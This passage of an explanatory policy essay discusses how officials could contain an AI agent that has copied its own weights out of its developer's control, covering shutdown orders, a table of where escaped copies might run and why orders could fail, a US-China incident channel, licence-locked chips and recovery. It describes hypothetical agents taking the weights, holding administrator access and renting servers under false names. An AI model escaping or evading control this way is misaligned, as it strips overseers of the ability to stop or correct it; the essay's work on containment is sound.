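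Officials then decide whether to issue an emergency shutdown order, which would require a developer or host to suspend a system at once. In December 2026, California could not issue one. Federal officials might try export controls again, but those are designed to keep technology from foreigners and are poorly suited to an agent misbehaving on its developer's own computers. Under California's proposal, the company would already be acting, and the state might only need to confirm what it had done. If the company hesitated because the model earned most of its revenue, the state could order it to suspend only that model.

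Containing such a system depends mainly on where its copies are, because an order works only if someone who receives it controls the machine a copy runs on.

| Where the model runs | Who can stop it | How an order could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own servers | The developer's staff | Agents hold administrator access, or staff don't know about every version |
| A cloud company in the same country | The cloud company | The law binds developers but not hosts, or the agent rented the server under a false name |
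| A server abroad | The host or its government | The foreign government is slow, unwilling or has no power to act |
| Computers whose owners downloaded or stole the weights | Each owner | Nobody has a list of them |

Most current proposals would help in the situation in the first row. Even there, traditional defences such as firewalls may not be enough. Somani and colleagues warn that containment could fail if a system gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed. They want containment measures that people can use quickly and adapt to the situation.

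For the second row, the law has to cover hosts as well as developers. California's plan to prepare procedures with cloud providers is a good start, but those would naturally be the providers the developer uses, and an escaped copy could be running on another provider's servers. Officials would need the power to order any host to preserve evidence and suspend a particular account within hours, and hosts would need a contact point staffed day and night.

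The third row requires diplomacy. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced that it and China would set up a channel for AI incidents. If a copy from the Californian company turned up on a server in Shanghai, American officials could use the channel to say where it was and that it wasn't an attack by the United States. The second message might matter more, because a government that finds a foreign AI system in its networks could easily mistake it for espionage. The channel gives neither country the right to order a shutdown in the other. The Americans would also have to reveal something about a valuable model to their main competitor, which would tempt them to wait until they were sure. Agreeing in advance on the minimum that each side must disclose would make delay less likely.

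There is currently no good answer for the last row. According to Al Bayan, California's report acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that would work only with a valid operating licence. Axios describes this as the ultimate kill switch, since withholding the licence would cut off a model's computing power wherever the chip was. It would not affect the millions of chips that people already own. Whoever controlled the licences would also have enormous power over everyone else's computers, so the earlier objections about abuse and sabotage would be stronger.

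Recovery starts once the company has shut down the copies it can find. Engineers restore damaged systems from backups, replace passwords and work out how the agent got the weights. Customers need some other way to work in the meantime, which is another reason for hospitals and power companies to keep staff who can manage without the model.

Someone then has to decide whether the model may run again. In California's proposal, officials would lift the order when the imminent danger had passed, but they may never know that it has if a copy might still be hidden on a rented server. Keeping the developer's own service off wouldn't remove a copy elsewhere, so the state should decide when to restart the service separately from when to end the search. It could let the service resume once the developer had shown an independent tester that the same route to the weights no longer worked, and keep searching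 for the missing copy. The developer can meet that condition, whereas thezvi doubted that Anthropic could make the repair the administration demanded in June.
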